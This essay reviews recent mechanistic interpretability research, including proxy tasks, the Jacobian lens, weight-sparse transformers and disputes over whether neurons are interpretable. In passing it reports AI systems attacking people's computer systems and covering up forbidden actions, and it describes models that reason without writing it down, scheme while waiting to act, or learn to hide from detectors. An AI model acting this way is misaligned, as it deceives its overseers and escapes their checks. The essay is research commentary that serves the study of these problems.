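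The team's alternative starts from a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and a proxy task, which is measurable on today's models and stands in for that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. The team asks whether success on the task would make a researcher believe the goal was closer. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss a model that lies without writing so.

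The essay recommends that researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering or probing, and build something more complicated only if those fail. The team allows open-ended exploration but tries to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable. The essay also argues that ambitious reverse engineering should be judged by what it achieves in such tasks, not by approximation error.

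### Would it rule out great discoveries?

One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major scientific discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Nanda had made much the same point in his 2023 warning about basic science.

The team responds to this kind of objection in the essay with "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but agree that some researchers should do it. The team thinks that too many already do because they enjoy it, and that people are more likely to spend too long on a failing idea than to give up too soon. It admits that it struggles to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is, so its claim that too many people do this work rests on an impression. Another commenter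 replied that most progress comes from small improvements anyway.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit, the essay's main example, partly supports the critics. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting behaviour and explores it freely. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the work. The essay describes the team as unusually good at this kind of exploration and expresses doubt that most readers should copy its approach.

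A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raises a different problem. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort, yet it is judged by the same score as methods that ignore them. The methods that score best survive, even if they explain nothing. Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to find a hidden goal or predict the effect of a new intervention. But a researcher who values an explanation for its own sake, or expects it to become useful decades later, will still do badly under these rules. Leo Gao, who works on ambitious interpretability, replied in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that reports of the old programme's death were "greatly exaggerated".

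### Are networks too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further than Nanda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a complex system may not reduce to a short account of its mechanisms. In one example, researchers worked for months on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and gained only partial insights, which held up poorly when the format of the task changed. According to Glitchwire's *rethinking mechanistic interpretability in ai*, Hendrycks would rather study networks from the top down, looking for large-scale patterns as meteorologists do.

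They are probably right that no complete account can be short. A model that can list the London boroughs has to store their names somewhere, because no neat principle will generate them, and the same is true of millions of other facts. But a long account can still be readable if each entry makes sense by itself, as in an encyclopaedia. Short accounts of particular behaviours have also passed serious tests, such as Anthropic's swap of Texas for California. The Chinchilla result is a reason to test such accounts on varied inputs before trusting them.

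Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers this sort of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. Researchers can run cleaner experiments on a network than on a cell. But biologists have learned a great deal without a complete account of any organism, so the comparison supports partial understanding better than full understanding. Hendrycks's practical advice has also held up well. The harm probes and the test-awareness direction both treat a concept as a pattern across many neurons, and neither requires tracing a circuit.

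### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the goal of full understanding, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, a few weeks before Amodei's target year of 2027. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continued some basic research, including on how models think and how their training generalises.

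Lindsey starts from what safety work now needs, rather than from disappointing results as Nanda did. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and what in its situation had led to them. Anthropic also wanted to catch misbehaviour as it happened and to predict how training would affect later models.

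Written reasoning was meanwhile becoming a less reliable source. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the advice to start with the simplest method. Google DeepMind could explain Gemini's behaviour at shutdown because the model's confusion appeared in its written reasoning. If a future model does not write such confusion down, investigators will have to look for it in the activations.

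The Jacobian lens, which Lindsey's team introduced in 2026, is a tool for doing that. It reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers, in the form of tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how it works and how they improved it. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which records how much each number in a later part of a calculation would change if one slightly changed each number in an earlier part. These slopes vary with the text, so the lens averages them over many token positions:

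J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Multiplying a layer's activations by this average estimates their effect further on, which the lens turns into tokens. On the question about the state containing Dallas, a lens that worked well would show "Texas" partway through, although the model answers only "Austin".

Some positions produce very noisy slopes, which distort the average. In the improved version, the J++ lens, the researchers sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each one, and combine them using learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In the team's tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

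Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The lens has one advantage over tools in which a language model describes activations in prose. As *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out, those descriptions can include thoughts that the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. The lens applies a single fixed table at each layer, so researchers can work backwards from a token to the activations that produced it. But the lens is easiest to check on problems where people already know the intermediate step. A monitor for deception would have to recognise steps that nobody had anticipated, and some of those may be hard to express in a few tokens.

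## The case for still aiming at full understanding: sparse weights and single neurons

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to nearer goals, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that full understanding is still worth aiming at, for two reasons. The first is that very different explanations can fit the same behaviour. A model may behave well because it is honest, or because it is scheming and waiting for a better moment to act. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong. A debugger shows the program's internal state, and programmers who start using one often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

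Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably differ a great deal from today's, and nobody can tell when a safety method will stop working without knowing why it works. A commenter on the essay added that developers who train a model against a simple detector may teach it to hide whatever the detector reacts to. If they understood what caused the problem, they could fix the cause instead.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress. They can replace activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also remove everything outside a supposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

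Another commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even someone who looked up only the relevant part would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter also saw little difference between pragmatic work and research that aims only for more reliable explanations than other methods give. Gao's research starts with much simpler networks, which people have a better chance of checking thoroughly.

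### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, but in the sparse models it connects to only a few, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many places. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

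The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The program gave every component i a switch mᵢ, equal to 1 if the component stays and 0 if it goes:

xᵢ → mᵢ xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) x̄ᵢ

Here xᵢ is the component's activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training text. A removed component always outputs this average, so it carries no information about the input. The program adjusts the switches to keep errors low with as few components as possible.

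The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text similarly well. The sparse model could still do the task when the team removed everything outside the circuit, and did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation, d, on either kind of opening mark. Another has an activation, s, that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. When the model has to close the quotation, an attention head in a later layer looks back over the earlier tokens and gives each token t a share of its attention that depends on d:

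share of t = exp(q dₜ) / Σ exp(q dⱼ)

where q is a positive constant. The head outputs the average of s, weighted by these shares. The opening mark has by far the highest d, so it gets nearly all the attention. If q times d were 6 for the mark and 0 for nine other tokens, for example, the mark's share would be 98%. The output is therefore close to the opening mark's own value of s, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

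A different circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages the output of an open-bracket detector over all the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the detector outputs 1 at each open bracket, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. A long enough nested list should therefore make the model fail. Gao and colleagues tried this on the complete model, which failed as predicted, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because people would have had little reason to expect the failure without knowing the circuit.

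The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked out each by hand in about a day. Even so, this is a large improvement on earlier work. In 2022, researchers studying a behaviour of roughly similar complexity in an ordinary model found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLP layers.

At a given size, a sparser model is worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves both its ability and its readability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some of today's models have trillions of weights. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix has to be 1,000 times larger to hold the same number of working connections, and the training method still computes adjustments for the zeros. The researchers call such models "extremely inefficient"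 and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ones.

They hope to use sparse models to explain existing ones instead. In early experiments they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. If the translations are accurate, people can study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the sparse model may still leave out something that the ordinary model uses.

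### Did researchers misread the first neurons?

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* and of the curve detector studies, now thinks that ordinary networks are readable without any copy. He works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and his colleagues had misread their evidence for superposition in InceptionV1.

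The most important case was the car feature that spread into neurons for dogs. The 2020 group thought the network was storing the car feature there so that a later layer could recover it. If so, some later neuron should respond to that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that none does, and that the circuit shows only ordinary generalisation. The group published no other example, and he knows of none from anyone else. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition, but the mathematics of the toy models still shows that it can happen when a network has too little room.

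Cammarata also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. He thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. This explanation fits a cat's face and the front of a car better than it fits cat legs, which also excite the neuron.

Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks are more persuasive. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with later design improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

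He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition explained the messy neurons, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each one. He found that their neurons represented broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several more specific ones. This tests the two explanations because they predict different results, but the strength of the evidence depends on what counts as "easily interpretable", which is a matter of judgement.

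### One job per neuron

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

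His figures for language models count "poles" rather than neurons. The ReLU neurons described earlier never output a negative number, but many modern models use neurons that multiply two sums:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The input x comes from the residual stream, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoother version of the ReLU. Since u · x can be positive or negative, so can the activation a. Each sign is called a pole, and a neuron's two poles can have different roles.

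In preliminary checks of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

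The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who includes weak activations could call this one broad topic or several related ones. Faulty tools can also make the figure too low. One tool analysed only the text before each token, so it did not detect that the *Titanic* neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough guide and kept it mainly because early readers wanted a number.

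*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, who had defended interpretability against its sceptics, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before.

### Testing the descriptions

Three weeks after that report, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of its many separate groups of neurons, called experts.

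In one experiment they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the expert neurons' useful output on any given token comes from a small minority of them. This doesn't show that anyone can understand those neurons. OpenAI's compute comparison for GPT-4 also suggests that a 2.9% rise in loss may not be negligible.

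The team then used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy. Knowing that a neuron responds to Colorado is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but predicting whether the neuron will fire on a passage about Utah requires a more exact description. The team also found a Colorado neuron with a second, rare response to "Tornado", which a short description may leave out.

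In a more demanding test, similar to one Gao proposed, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. They then put back activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the repairable damage. They had to be about the right size at the right tokens to do this, so the descriptions contain information about what the neurons do. But this result covers only strong activations, and errors that are small for one neuron could add up if researchers replaced thousands at once, as they did in Anthropic's replacement model.

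The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be unlikely if their descriptions of those neurons were wrong. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, though they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But people outside the company have reached similar conclusions. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description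 of a model's activity as sparse autoencoder features.

### What a neuron adds to the model

Jasmine Shone, who took part in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic approached the question from the other end. Most earlier studies asked what makes a neuron fire. But whatever the reason, a neuron always adds the same direction w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation a:

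contribution = a × w

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to turn these contributions into words. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about two unrelated topics, password-cracking software and who wrote the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second.

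In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron can add different things on different occasions. The lens also outputs tokens, so it can't by itself show whether the two Johns are one concept or two that share a name. But the finding shows that a neuron can look confusing when judged by its inputs and still have a simple effect.

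The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered with extra training. This fits Nanda's rule that autoencoders are better at finding unexpected things than at detecting known ones. Unlike autoencoders, neurons can be used without first training a dictionary.

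### Neurons or learned features?

Neurons also have the advantage of being the layer's actual parts, unlike an autoencoder's features, so a list of them is complete. People can still describe a neuron wrongly, but researchers can at least identify which neuron the description gets wrong.

A concept may still lie in a combination of neurons. In Anthropic's one-layer model, for example, the single neuron closest to the Arabic feature responded to non-English languages in general. Cammarata could reasonably call this a broad concept in a small network. But the model also used the narrower concept of Arabic, and someone who described each neuron correctly would have had to look at several together to find it.

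Older evidence also counts against using neurons to explain networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to understand. But AlexNet is an image network from 2012, and if Cammarata is right that design faults made the old networks messy, the result may not apply to newer ones.

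*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Every layer has to pass its results through the stream, so the need to save space is much greater there. If neurons also used overlapping directions, the interference would create too much noise. On this view, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need other tools for the stream.

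### More neurons for every token

Goodfire measured sparsity in a single model. The pseudonymous study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, the share of neurons kept fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number kept still rose about twentyfold.

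| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one second each, a person would need about 80 hours to examine the 286,000 neurons for a single token. AI agents could work much faster, but someone would then have to judge whether their summary was right.

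inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. Once it is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. These are useful corrections to the claim about sparsity. They don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret, so the study's title goes further than its evidence. Its authors plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately.

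### Readable parts and an understood network

Even if the 90% figure is right, a network with readable neurons could remain poorly understood. In Nanda's clock-arithmetic network, someone could correctly describe a neuron as active for numbers at regular intervals without realising that the network was adding angles. The method becomes clear only from how the neurons work together. In a language model, descriptions of MLP neurons also leave attention unexplained. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and *Media Monitor* reports him saying that some readers have taken his claims too far.

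Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the prospects for interpretability much. Both reactions came before Goodfire's November paper. That paper makes the idea harder to dismiss as a hunch, but it doesn't answer Hilton's objection, because it tests descriptions of neurons rather than explanations of whole computations.

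The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that the field began partly to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour. Such behaviour may depend on responses that are rare in ordinary text. A description of a neuron's usual activity could be accurate almost all the time and still miss the case an auditor is looking for.
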